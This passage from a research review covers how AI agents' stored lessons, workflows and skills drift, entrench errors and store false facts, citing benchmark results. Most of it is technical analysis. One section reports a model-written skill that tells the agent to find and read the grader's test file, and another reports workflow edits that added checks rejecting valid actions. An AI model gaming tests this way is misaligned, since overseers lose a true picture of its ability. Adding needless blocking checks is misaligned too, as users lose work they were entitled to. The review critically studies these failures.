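Before a model can write a lesson that covers several tasks, it has to decide which tasks belong together. Zhang and colleagues found many mistakes at this stage when the model had to turn every new puzzle into a lesson immediately. One lesson about keeping the objects inside a frame also included steps for finding an object of the same shape outside the frame and using its colour to mark the centre of the inner object. The model had taken these extra steps from two other families of puzzles, and none of the six families uses the whole procedure.

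Misgrouping can leave a store with advice for only one kind of task. After ten passes through 19 puzzles from all six families, one store contained a single lesson, which was to find the largest frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out the remaining objects. The researchers then gave the agent a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. Without memory, GPT-5.4 wrote a short program that was correct on all ten test grids. With the lesson, it mistook the colour it should have erased for the colour of a frame, and its program failed on all ten.

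On ALFWorld, GPT-5-nano once merged 50 lessons totalling about 48,500 characters into one lesson of 1,960 characters. Three agents completed 35 to 37 of 48 tasks with the original lessons, 24 to 29 with the merged lesson, and 15 to 19 with no memory. The drop after merging resembles the context collapse in Dynamic Cheatsheet, except that the merged lesson was still better than no memory.

A lesson may also give sound advice but lose the condition for using it. In 8 of the 48 ALFWorld test tasks, the agent had to examine an object under a desk lamp. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote ten general lessons, and GPT-5-nano then rewrote the memory 200 times as new attempts arrived. By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons contained advice to light the target with the desk lamp, whatever the task. A useful lesson that cooling and cleaning are simpler than heating had disappeared. The largest agent's score fell from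 41 tasks to 22, compared with 19 without memory.

Another lesson lost its condition in ExpeL, a memory system that edits its lessons and records votes for them. This lesson, the top one on ALFWorld, began as specific advice for tasks in which the agent must examine one object with another. After 80 updates, it had become advice to take the simplest action that advanced the current goal. After 200, it was mainly advice to prioritise actions that advance the current goal, which gives an agent almost nothing to act on. By then the lesson had 99 votes, far more than any other, because the system added a vote with each edit and never reset the count when the content changed. At least 46 of those votes were for earlier versions.

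The desk-lamp advice is hard to classify because it shows both semantic and procedural drift. The drift is semantic because the lesson now goes beyond what the original attempts supported, and procedural because the agent now works badly. Each kind can be checked differently. Comparing the lesson with the original attempts would immediately reveal the missing condition. Measuring performance would reveal it only on tasks that don't need a lamp, because the broader lesson works as well as the original on lamp tasks like those that produced it.

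Neither check catches every bad lesson. Comparing a lesson with the original record would miss a clumsy workaround that the agent had recorded accurately. Measuring performance might miss the final ExpeL lesson, which has lost its meaning but may do little harm beyond taking up space.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, tested how the scope of a lesson affects the harm it does. An agent wrote a lesson after each episode, and the researchers measured its effect on three groups of other tasks: those where the lesson should help, those that looked similar but needed a different approach, and those the agent had already solved. The lessons often helped in the first group. In the other two, broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. When the researchers later narrowed the harmful lessons, many became safer and kept their benefit. The study was exploratory,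 but this is good evidence that the advice in those lessons was sound and that they did harm because they didn't say when it applied.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and keep conditions that don't matter. On ALFWorld, ACE's lesson for tasks that involve heating an object and putting it somewhere was that once a mug is hot, the agent should usually put it straight into the cabinet. But these tasks can also involve other objects, and the destination may be a countertop, a fridge or a shelf. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave a model puzzles from a single family, it continued to solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) calls this *skill overfitting*. If a method keeps changing a skill to pass the training tasks it has just failed, the skill can become a list of fixes for those tasks.

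Telling a model to write more general or more specific lessons therefore can't solve both problems. A good lesson about the desk lamp should keep the type of task and drop the particular object, but a model that has seen only one example can't tell which details to keep.

### Drift in the history of edits

Testing every edit before accepting it doesn't prevent drift if each test covers only one task. *SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong "teacher" agent to improve a weaker "student". When the student fails a training task, the teacher tries it too. An editing agent compares the two attempts and proposes a change to the student's skills. The student then retries the task, and the system keeps the change only if the student succeeds.

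The editing agent can normally look up earlier changes, the reasons for them and the attempts behind them. Shi and colleagues removed this access and found three patterns in the resulting edits.

In *case-specific drift*, a rule is repeatedly changed to fit the latest example. For instance, one rule covered numerical answers to questions about scanned documents. An early edit required the student to keep units, as in "10 mg". Another excluded units that the question had already given, and a third changed the rule again for currency. Each edit was reasonable for the case that prompted it. When the editing agent had access to the history, it instead wrote two stable rules, one about units in the question and one about currency symbols in the document.

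*Skill bloat* is a buildup of rules that are correct but too narrow. For spreadsheet tasks, the skill grew to 50 rules, some tied to specific cells such as P6:Q6. When the editing agent had the history, it merged the same kinds of evidence into six rules about general operations, such as looking up values and calculating rolling totals.

In a *destructive update*, a new fix overwrites an old one. One spreadsheet rule explained how to calculate a bonus across several income tiers. A later edit made the rule more like a general instruction to write runnable code instead of pseudocode. The edit fixed a real failure but weakened the instructions for calculating the bonus.

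Access to the history raised the student's average score from 58.7% to 66.8%, but the benefit varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No skills | Skills edited without history | Skills edited with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 22.4% | 27.4% | 54.8% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 9.3% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 86.9% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| ALFWorld | 30.6% | 85.1% | 86.6% |
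| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 68.1% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

LiveMath accounts for about two thirds of the average gain, but none of the three examples comes from it. Skill bloat can't explain the LiveMath gain either, because the skill had five rules without the history and four with it. On DocVQA, where the rule about units kept changing, the history added only 1.9 points. The spreadsheet examples and scores are more consistent with each other. Each score comes from a single run, so the study is clearer about how these patterns arise than about how much they hurt performance.

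Even without the history, the skills were better than no skills on every benchmark. Because a skill can drift and still be useful, a developer who compares the agent only with its no-memory baseline will find the drift hard to notice.

### What lessons still contribute

Repeated consolidation can also improve a lesson. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows another desk-lamp lesson from ALFWorld, which began as a concrete action and gained support from tasks with different kinds of objects. A later version no longer listed the objects, which was correct because the action didn't depend on them. This is one example from one run, so it doesn't establish how often models remove the right details.

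Some of the harm that researchers attribute to memory is ordinary variation between runs. According to *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), an agent may fail a task it solved before simply because results vary from one attempt to the next, and with some memory systems such failures are no more common than in a second run without memory. Among tasks that the agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it, 52% of the failures came from following a memory entry, usually a wrong one.

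The same paper presents WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to a summary of the attempt behind it and then to the raw record. It raised scores by an average of 10.7 points compared with no memory, and by 3.2 points compared with the same lessons without the links. The lessons alone therefore added about 7.5 points, more than twice as much as the links.

Raw episodes are nevertheless a strong alternative to lessons. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on ALFWorld using GPT-5.4-mini, repeating each test four times:

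| Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 51.6% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1% |
| ACE | 75.3% |
| 16 logs of earlier attempts | 76.8% |
| All logs | 91.1% |

A model had summarised each attempt once, so these logs were not entirely raw, but it had never merged one attempt with another. The comparison therefore supports keeping separate records of attempts, but doesn't show that all summarising is harmful. The logs also didn't always perform best. On AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE completed 74% of tasks, while the best selection of logs completed 70%.

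An agent can't keep adding logs to its prompt forever. In the grid-puzzle experiments, 1,200 solved puzzles took up about 733,000 tokens. At that rate, a million-token context window would fill up after roughly 1,600 puzzles, and most office or programming tasks produce much longer records. Selecting a few logs for each task saves space, but the agent then has to find the right ones and work out again what they have in common.

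An agent eventually has to turn some of its experience into lessons, but it can at least wait until it has several examples to compare. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model 32 puzzles per update instead of one, final accuracy rose from 43.2% to 59.0%. This was still well below the 76.6% the agent achieved when it used the solved puzzles themselves instead of lessons.

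## How reuse entrenches poor workflows and faulty skills

A workflow can hold an agent back even if no model rewrites it. Each time a similar task arrives, the agent retrieves and follows the steps that worked before, and the system stores another success for them.

Suppose an accounting agent often has to find out how much a customer owes. The first time, it overlooks a reporting tool that would give the answer in three calls. Instead, it opens the customer's invoices page by page and subtracts the payments, which takes nine calls. This workaround usually gives the right answer, so the system stores it, and the agent uses it for the next 100 requests. Those requests take 900 calls instead of the 300 they would have taken with the reporting tool.

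Trying the reporting tool would have been worthwhile. A failed try would waste three calls, while a successful one on the first of the 100 requests would save 600, so trying makes sense if the chance of success is more than about 0.5% (3/603). But the agent has no reason to look for another method while the stored one keeps succeeding.

An agent may keep using a strategy even when it is failing. *AdaMEM* (2026) describes this *strategy inertia* in an agent that decides for itself when to replace its strategy. The agent sometimes treats a failing plan as one it hasn't finished exploring, and follows it until no steps remain.

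### How closely agents follow past records

Entrenchment depends on agents repeating what they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents, mostly running GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. Each agent has a memory of earlier tasks and outputs, and receives the one to four entries most similar to its current task as examples.

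For every task, Xiong and colleagues measured input similarity, between the new task and the tasks in the retrieved records, and output similarity, between the agent's output and the outputs in those records. The hospital agent, for instance, finds its matches by the cosine similarity of the tasks' embeddings. The researchers tracked the running average of each measure over the sequence of tasks. As the memory grew, the agents found closer matches, and their outputs became more like the stored ones. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following* and also saw it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

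This correlation doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because similar tasks usually have similar correct answers and an agent with no memory would show some of the same pattern. In a more convincing experiment, the driving agent received the same retrieved examples, but with correct outputs in place of the stored ones. Its performance improved immediately, so errors in the records had been causing errors in new outputs. When the agent stored every attempt, or every attempt that a model approved, the performance gap widened over time. The paper calls this process *error propagation*, in which a wrong output enters the memory, misleads the agent on a similar task, and leads to another wrong record.

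The choice of what to store made a large difference to two of the three agents:

| What the agent adds to its starting examples | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

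Some records look relevant but give little help. In *misaligned experience replay*, the task in a record closely resembles the new one, but the agent's output is quite different from the stored output. To remove such records, Xiong and colleagues deleted any that the agent had used several times with poor average results. The deletions raised success by a further 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points when results were judged by the correct answers. But when a model judged the results, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the model rejected useful records.

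Xiong and colleagues report that combining selective storage with selective deletion gained an average of 10 points over storing everything. The gain depended heavily on the judge. By the figures in their tables, it was about 17 points with the correct answers available but only 4.5 with a model as judge, and the network agent ended up six points worse. Developers rarely have the correct answers to the tasks they give an agent. Even if they did, the accounting agent would keep its workaround, because the workaround produces correct answers.

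### How faults pass into new workflows and skills

A system that stores only successful attempts also has to determine which attempts succeeded. Agent Workflow Memory uses a model to judge each attempt and writes workflows from those that pass. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) tested it on web tasks and found that about half of its workflows for a shopping site came from failed attempts (49.5% with a Gemini model and 52.3% with a GPT model).

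Before adding a new workflow, the system checks only whether the workflow overlaps in meaning with an existing one. A wrong workflow can therefore enter the store and guide every later task of the same type. The check could also keep the wrong workflow in place by rejecting a corrected version as a duplicate.

Errors can also spread through the records of an agent's work. When an agent follows a faulty rule, the record of that attempt contains the faulty actions. A model that later draws lessons from the record may write the same fault into a new rule without seeing the old one. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this *error reproduction*. Deleting the original rule does not remove the record or the new rule.

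They compared several kinds of memory over ten rounds of updates, using three models and three benchmarks (ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld). Averaged over all nine combinations, the agents' success rates on held-out tasks were:

| Memory | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Stored rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Stored rules and records of past attempts | 49.3% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
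| Records, plus temporary guidance written for each task | 59.9% |

Adding stored rules to the records lowered success in seven of the nine combinations. The rules may have spread errors, but they may also have lost useful detail when a model wrote or rewrote them. The direct evidence that errors were reproduced is a set of associations between earlier and later rules, which the paper describes only as consistent with that explanation.

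In the best-performing design, the agent discards its guidance after each task, but records of attempts made under bad guidance stay in the store, so an error can still return through them. The program that chooses what kind of guidance to write gives a bonus to kinds it has rarely tried. The accounting agent needs similar encouragement to try the reporting tool, but this bonus applies to ways of using the records, not to ways of doing the task.

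A fault can spread more directly if the model reads existing skills while writing new ones. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the process as

$$M_r = M_{r-1} \cup S_r, \qquad S_r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid M_{r-1})$$

Here $M_r$ is the pool of skills after round $r$, $S_r$ is the set of skills added in that round, and $\pi$ is the process that writes them. Since $\pi$ depends on the previous pool, a defective skill can influence every skill the model writes later.

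One such skill concerned conflicts in git, a program that tracks versions of code. In the next round, it led to two more skills, for merging and rebasing, which are ways of combining changes. Both remained after the researchers deleted the original, and the agent kept failing four of seven git-related tasks.

Shang and colleagues ran their main experiment with the model Hy3 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. They used 50 tasks as the source of new skills, 14 to check the skills, and 25 for a final test. With three general skills written by hand, the agent solved 46% of the 50 source tasks. The researchers then let it write its own skills for five rounds, once with every skill admitted and once with a gate that tested skills first:

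| Round | Skills, no gate | Success, no gate | Skills, with gate | Success, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Without the gate, performance peaked in round three and then fell by 12 points. Removing the eight skills that had caused harm raised the final score from 50% to 52%, recovering 14% of the loss by the paper's unrounded figures. Also removing the skills descended from them recovered just over half of the loss.

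The damage is reversible under Shang and colleagues' own equation, although they conclude otherwise. The pool only ever grew, so the final 179 skills still included all 105 from round three. Deleting the 74 added later would restore the earlier pool and, apart from random variation, its score of 62%. The experiment does show that deleting individual faulty skills is a poor repair. Going back to an earlier version would work better, although it would also discard any good skills the agent had written since.

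The rise and fall is also less certain than it looks in the table. Twelve points are six of the 50 tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals were about 30 points wide. The trends with and without the gate each come from a single series of five scores, which is weak evidence for the shape of a curve, although Shang and colleagues argue that chance couldn't produce such different trends. The pattern is more believable because lessons in other experiments also helped at first and then did harm.

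### Testing skills before the agent uses them

The gate applies three checks to each new skill. A program first checks the skill's format. The agent then tries the 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill, and the skill passes if it doesn't lower the success rate. Finally, a model checks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice. Two skills that are harmless on their own can still conflict, so the system adds skills to the active set one at a time and keeps each one only if it raises the score on the 14 tasks.

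The 72% in round five is optimistic because it was measured on the same 50 tasks that supplied the skills. On the 25 test tasks, the agent solved 11 (44%) with the gated skills and eight (32%) with the three handwritten ones. That comparison doesn't include the ungated skills, so it can't show how much the gate contributed.

Shang and colleagues compared all three sets on another benchmark, in which the agent turns each of 200 written instructions into a single command. It scored 57.5% with the handwritten skills, 65.5% with the ungated ones and 69.0% with the gated ones. On these short tasks, even the contaminated, ungated set scored 8 points higher than the handwritten skills, and the gate added only 3.5 points more.

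The gate is unreliable because it uses only 14 held-out tasks. One task changes the score by seven points, so the gate can easily admit a slightly harmful skill or reject a useful one by chance. Repeatedly picking the best combination on the same tasks also favours skills that happen to suit them. The replay still seems to be the most important check. The final score fell from 72% to 62% without it, compared with 68% without the model's review and 70% without the format check.

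### Retiring skills after use

A system can also remove skills according to their results. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Library Drift*, a term they use for a skill library that has become worse than having no skills at all. They chose 100 programming problems that Claude Opus 4.7 could not solve consistently, with 60 for learning and 40 for testing. Over 100 rounds, the model wrote skills from its failures, and the system scored each skill as

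$$\hat c = \frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{trials}}$$

It retired a skill if its score was −0.10 or lower after at least 100 trials. It kept at most 50 active skills, dropping the lowest-scoring one to make room for a new one. The share of test problems solved rose from 25.8% to an average of 58.4% in the last rounds.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues call $\hat c$ a contribution score, but it doesn't compare results with and without the skill. If $p$ is the share of trials using the skill that succeed, then $\hat c = 2p - 1$, and the rule retires the skill when $p$ is 45% or less. It would therefore retire a skill that raised success on hard problems from 26% to 40%, but could keep one that lowered success on easy problems from 95% to 60%. If the accounting agent's workaround succeeded 95 times in 100, it would score 0.90 and the rule would keep it.

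A stricter rule retired skills that scored 0 or lower after 20 trials. Only two skills remained, and performance fell by 1.9 percentage points, equivalent to less than one of the 40 test problems. The researchers attribute the collapse to judging skills on too little evidence. But the rule also removed any skill that succeeded at most half the time, on problems where the model's initial accuracy was about 30%.

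Despite the paper's title, none of its eight variants turns off skill retirement or removes the limit on active skills. The experiment therefore shows that a managed library can improve, but not that an unmanaged one would drift. Doubling the limit to 100 skills produced almost the same average gain, with more variation between runs.

Being able to reject skills mattered more. In the full system, where a model could reject every skill the search found, performance rose by 32.8 points from the first ten rounds to the last ten. It rose by 7.7 points when the system always used the top search result. Each problem needed only one model call, so agents that work through many steps might behave differently.

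### Whether a model can repair its skills

*SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that models differ in how well they maintain skills. It tested 11 models on 166 workplace tasks, divided into 20 families of eight or nine tasks that share an underlying workflow. An agent starts each family with no skills. After every task, the model sees the task record and feedback on what was wrong or missing, and can then add, revise or delete skills.

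Six models did better with their own skills than without any, four did worse and one did the same. Claude Opus 4.6 improved most, from 104 completed tasks to 118 (62.7% to 71.1%). GPT-5.3 Codex used a stored skill on 85% of its tasks, but its completion rate was 6 percentage points lower than without skills. The other three models that did worse each completed one fewer task. *ContinualSkillBench*, which covers five areas with 100 linked subtasks in each, also found that the benefit of working through tasks in sequence varied widely between models and subjects.

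Zhao and colleagues observed that once a model had stored an incorrect skill, its later attempts often repeated the mistake, though they don't count how often this happened. In their view, most models could write skills, but models differed mainly in whether they could recognise and repair bad ones.

Opus 4.6 made such a repair to a spreadsheet skill. The agent had used a program that writes formulas without calculating them, so the cells looked empty to the grader. The agent tried inserting the calculated values directly into the file, but repeated insertions corrupted the formulas. Opus 4.6 then revised the skill so that the agent would calculate all the values first and insert them in one pass.

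The same skill also has a more doubtful first step, which is to find and read the test file that the grader will use. This helps on a benchmark, but an agent preparing a real budget would have no such file. The feedback rewarded passing the test, so it could entrench a trick for passing tests just as well as a good spreadsheet technique.

In this experiment, Opus 4.6 completed only 51% of tasks (the paper's appendix also gives a figure of 47%) when it received the full record of its earlier tasks instead of skills. It completed more with no memory at all. Logs of earlier attempts worked better than lessons in ALFWorld, but given this result, developers can't assume that keeping everything is safer.

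### New steps that harm old tasks

Attempts to improve a workflow can entrench extra steps. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied EvoAgentX, in which a model rewrites a workflow in response to failures. They started with a workflow built for simple customer-service tasks in the airline, retail and telecom sectors, had the model revise it for complex tasks, and tested the revised workflow on both simple and complex tasks.

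The model kept adding steps to validate intermediate results. Each addition was reasonable, since one malformed result can ruin a long task. But together, the checks rejected unusual but valid actions and ended conversations the agent could still have completed. Yu and colleagues call the resulting loss *capability erosion*.

In another version, the prompt for each revision included the original workflow's main goals, output requirements and ways of avoiding failure, so that the model would preserve them. With GPT-5.1 making the revisions, this workflow completed 52.8% of the simple tasks, compared with 41.8% for the unrestricted one. It also completed more of the complex tasks, 33.4% compared with 23.9%, so handling them didn't require the extra checks. The comparison doesn't include the original workflow's score, so it doesn't show how much ability the agent lost.

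A skill library for mathematics showed a similar but much smaller effect. The library had limited space and dropped its least-used skills. As the problems moved from geometry to number theory, new skills pushed out useful geometry ones. Merging related skills and protecting the useful old ones raised final scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

Dropping the least-used skills also favours whatever the agent already does. If the accounting agent's library contained an unused skill for the reporting tool, the system would drop that skill first and keep the nine-call workaround.

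### Skills that break because something else changed

A skill can also stop working because a service, software package or web address has changed, whether or not the agent has ever used the skill. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, notes that such a skill can remain valid in form but fail in practice.

This kind of decay appears to be common. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 49 real skills and confirmed that 22 relied on something that had changed. Their program, SkillGuard, separates the outside details a skill depends on, such as a version number in an installation command, from those it only mentions, such as the same number in a comment. It then checks the details the skill depends on against live sources like package registries.

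It flagged 12 of the 22 outdated skills. It also flagged two that the researchers had labelled as up to date, but both turned out to be outdated. In a separate test of repairs, a model fixed 10% of skills when the prompt stated only that the skill was out of date, and 78% when the prompt identified the exact detail that had failed. None of the three repairs for changes to how a program logs in succeeded.

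Entrenchment needs a different remedy, because an entrenched workflow may still work. For example, the office agent copies a report page by page because the export button was once broken. After someone repairs the button, everything the workaround depends on is still there, so a program like SkillGuard would detect no problem. The agent has to try the button again to discover that it works.

*SkillOps* (2026) groups both problems under *skill technical debt*, the defects that build up as a system adds, reuses and patches skills and connects them to changing software. The term is useful for planning maintenance, but it can hide the difference between a skill that needs a new web address and one that the agent should replace with a better method.

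### Wasted steps are harder to detect

There is much stronger evidence that agents reuse wrong skills than that they get stuck with inefficient ones, because most studies measure whether an agent succeeds, not how much work it does. In these studies, an agent that completes a task in nine calls scores the same as one that completes it in three.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the WebShop workflow that had agents keep clicking to the next page, the average number of steps fell in both sets of runs. This is good direct evidence that a stored workflow can waste steps, but the workflow also caused failures, so an ordinary test of success would have been enough to find the problem.

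*SKILLFLOW* reports that six of its 11 models took fewer turns per task when using their own skills and five took more, with changes ranging from 1.2 fewer to 2.6 more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed as many tasks with skills as without them, but its cost per task rose by 46%. Its number of turns hardly changed, so the extra cost did not come from longer routes.

These figures can't rule out entrenchment, because the baseline is an agent with no skills. The accounting agent took nine calls on its first attempt, before it had stored anything. If it still takes nine a month later, such a comparison would show no increase, and only a comparison with the shorter route would show the waste.

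Other measures of efficiency have similar limits. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, the agent used 0.35 million tokens per attempt with the handwritten skills, 0.94 million with the final gated set and 1.19 million with the final ungated one. The prompt contained all the active skills, so much of the increase may have come from reading them. Yu and colleagues found that the unrestricted workflow's code grew much longer than the protected one's, but longer code doesn't always mean the agent takes more steps.

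One way to address the problem is to look for inefficiency in successful attempts. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) treats inefficient successes as a separate source of lessons, alongside failures, recoveries and clean successes. IBM is applying this method to one of its agents. The reviewing model still has to detect that a shorter route exists, which may be difficult if no recorded attempt took one.

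A direct test of entrenchment would use tasks with known short and long routes. Researchers could store the long route in one agent's memory, leave another agent's memory empty, and compare how many calls each makes. The difference would depend on how often the second agent finds the short route by itself. In the accounting example, if the second agent found the reporting tool half the time, it would average six calls per request. Over 100 requests, the agent that remembered the workaround would make 300 more calls than the one that started with an empty memory each time.

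## How unverified claims are stored as facts

An agent can discover that a workflow is bad when a task fails or takes too long, but a false fact often produces no such signal. If the agent's notes wrongly list a hotel as dog-friendly, the error may go unnoticed until a family arrives with their dog. The best time to catch the error is when the agent writes the note, because it still has the original conversation.

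False or unverified claims enter a memory store in three ways. First, the model can invent something while extracting facts from a conversation. *RGMem* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user plans a trip to London. The model correctly records the flight, the museum visit and the theatre ticket, then adds that the user wants a romantic weekend in Paris.

Second, the model can get an update wrong. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant recalls that the user's health improved to "Good". The user replies that it has worsened to "Poor", but the system records the improvement.

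Third, the model can copy a guess, a suggestion or a report accurately but leave out the words that marked it as one. The dog-friendly hotel, for example, began as the agent's guess. Models can also lose track of who made a claim. In another HaluMem example, the assistant mentions the user's supportive friends Linda and Mark. The user's reply names Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark.

### Names for the errors

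*Conversational Hallucination Drift* (Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya) sorts memory failures into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. In an omission, the model admits it could not find the answer, while in a confabulation it gives a wrong answer although the right one is in its context. Three people labelled a system's answers to 500 questions about long conversations and agreed closely (kappa of 0.91).

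These labels describe answers, but they can also help to sort stored entries. In this table, commission and distortion have their ordinary meanings of adding something false and changing something true:

| Type | What happened in the conversation | What the system stores |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | The user plans a trip to London | Wants a weekend in Paris |
| Omission | The user reports worse health | Nothing about it |
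| Distortion | The user has come to like parrots after disliking them | Dislikes parrots |
| Confabulation | The user names Linda and Joseph as friends | Mark is a friend |

The categories overlap more for memory entries than for answers. A model that extracts facts usually has the whole conversation in its context, so nearly every false entry would count as a confabulation. The meaning of "confabulation" isn't settled either. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term for errors that persist regardless of the prompt or settings, probably because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or can't access it. The paper calls an error a semantic illusion when the model has the knowledge but still answers incorrectly.

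### Scoring each stage separately

Most memory benchmarks score only the final answer, so they can't show whether a wrong answer came from a false entry, a missed update or a mistake by the model that answered. HaluMem scores extraction, updating and question answering separately. It feeds a system the conversations of 20 simulated users, one session at a time, and compares what the system has stored with a list of what it should have stored. The benchmark includes about 30,000 turns, 14,948 facts to remember and 3,467 questions. GPT-4o scores the results.

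The benchmark also plants false claims. The assistant mentions something untrue about the user, and the user neither confirms nor denies it. A good system should ignore these claims. In the version with about 160,000 tokens per user, the main results were:

| System | Facts stored | Planted claims stored | Updates made correctly | Updates made wrongly | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
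| Mem0 | 43% | 43% | 25.5% | 0.5% | 53% | 19% |
| Memobase | 15% | 19% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 35% | 30% |
| MemOS | 74% | 55% | 62.1% | 0.4% | 67% | 15% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 48% | 16.4% | 1.2% | 54% | 22% |

In the remaining cases, the system missed the update or had no answer. Several of the researchers also worked on MemOS, which has the best results in most columns.

Mem0 stored planted claims about as often as real facts, and Supermemory stored planted claims slightly more often than real facts. The comparison is rough because the scoring may be stricter for real facts. Still, these systems evidently did little to separate what the user had said from what the assistant had said. Memobase stored the fewest planted claims, but it also stored the fewest real facts.

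It is harder to tell how much the systems invented, because the accuracy score probably reflects irrelevant entries as well as invented ones. Mem0's entries averaged 61% accuracy. Those that matched an expected fact averaged 86%, so by the published counts, the other 5,700 or so averaged about 14%. That suggests a great deal of invention, but the benchmark is also meant to penalise irrelevant entries. When Chen and colleagues added unrelated questions and maths problems to the conversations, Supermemory wrote more than three times as many entries and its accuracy fell from 61% to 30%.

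Wrong updates look very rare in the table, partly because the systems made few updates. Mem0 missed 74% of the updates it needed to make and Memobase missed 94%, often because they had never stored the original fact. Of the updates each system made, the share that were wrong ranged from 0.7% for MemOS to about 10% for Memobase.

Chen and colleagues conclude that errors in extraction and updating carry over into the answers. Their main evidence is that systems with fuller memories gave better answers. In a second version of the benchmark, with about a million tokens per user, Mem0 stored only 3% of the facts, and its correct answers fell from 53% to 28%. The share of questions it couldn't answer doubled to 55%, while its wrong answers fell slightly, from 19% to 17%, so the missing facts mostly led to unanswered questions.

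In Liu and Zhao's study, when an agent retrieved an unsupported entry from memory to answer a question, its answer contained misinformation at least 96% of the time.

### Newer results on HaluMem

The memory system MOSAIC, from *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), stored 84% of the facts but only 30% of the planted claims in the shorter version of HaluMem. It answered 73% of questions correctly and 10% wrongly. These are clear improvements on MemOS, but some of the gain may come from the newer language model that MOSAIC ran on. The paper took the older systems' scores from HaluMem.

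MOSAIC had a higher rate of wrong updates than MemOS, at 2.9% compared with 0.4%. *TRUSTMEM* (2026), which has a verifier check every change to the memory, reports 46.8% of updates made correctly and 48.6% missed, which leaves about 4.5% wrong. As systems attempt more of the updates they used to miss, they may damage true entries more often.

MOSAIC compares each new entry with the most similar existing ones and uses a model to check for contradictions. In a test with 50 errors inserted into medical guidelines on high blood pressure, it detected 33, while no other system detected more than seven. But the other systems ran on GPT-4o, an older model. A contradiction check also can't catch a false claim that conflicts with nothing in the store, such as the weekend in Paris. If the false claim is already stored, MOSAIC may reject the true one, because it discards a new entry when it rates the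 existing evidence as stronger.

Deciding what to leave out of memory remains difficult. *ConMem* (2026) tested its method on 400 HaluMem cases, half valid memories and half distractors. The method kept 93.5% of the valid memories but also 61.5% of the distractors.

### Checking an entry against the conversation

A more direct safeguard is to have a model compare each new entry with the conversation before storing it. Liu and Zhao tested this on 391 entries written by real memory programs, 78 of which lacked support. Three models, each using three checking methods, approved 84% to 97% of the supported entries but also 59% to 90% of the unsupported ones. The most effective combination of model and method would reduce the unsupported share of the store from 20% to about 14%.

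Many false entries pass verification because their parts are true. For example, the entry "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence of the move, the job and the connection between them. A checker that finds evidence of the first two may overlook the third. In a controlled test, Liu and Zhao found that models accepted 65% to 88% of false combinations when the conversation contained plausible parts, but at most 10% when irrelevant passages replaced those parts.

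Making a check more thorough can lead a model to reject nearly every entry without making it any better at telling true entries from false ones. When Liu and Zhao asked the models to confirm four more details, all of them true, the share of valid entries approved fell from 93% to 3% for Gemma and from 97% to 36% for Llama, but barely changed for Qwen.

### When the claim may be true

Checking whether a claim is true isn't enough when its source matters. Suppose a document mentions that a user lives in Seattle, and the agent stores "The user lives in Seattle", which may well be correct. If the agent then changes the address on the user's account, it has treated someone else's report as the user's own statement. *When Memory Becomes Authority* calls this *authority collapse*, meaning that the agent keeps the claim but loses the information about what it may use the claim for.

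To measure this, the researchers built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but the user states it in only one. In one pair, a user asks about the cancellation policy for a reservation. In the first conversation, the user adds that their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the second, the user never mentions or confirms a home city, but the result of the policy lookup includes a third-party report that it is Asterhaven.

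A memory program then processes each conversation. If it stores "The user's home city is Asterhaven" for both, a later agent cannot tell from the text alone which entry came from the user. The benchmark counts the second entry as an upgrade because it gives the claim a higher status than its source justifies.

The researchers combined seven sets of instructions, most adapted from real memory products, with each of seven language models. Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations and, on average, in 17.8% of the conversations where the user had not made the claim. Averages for each model ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

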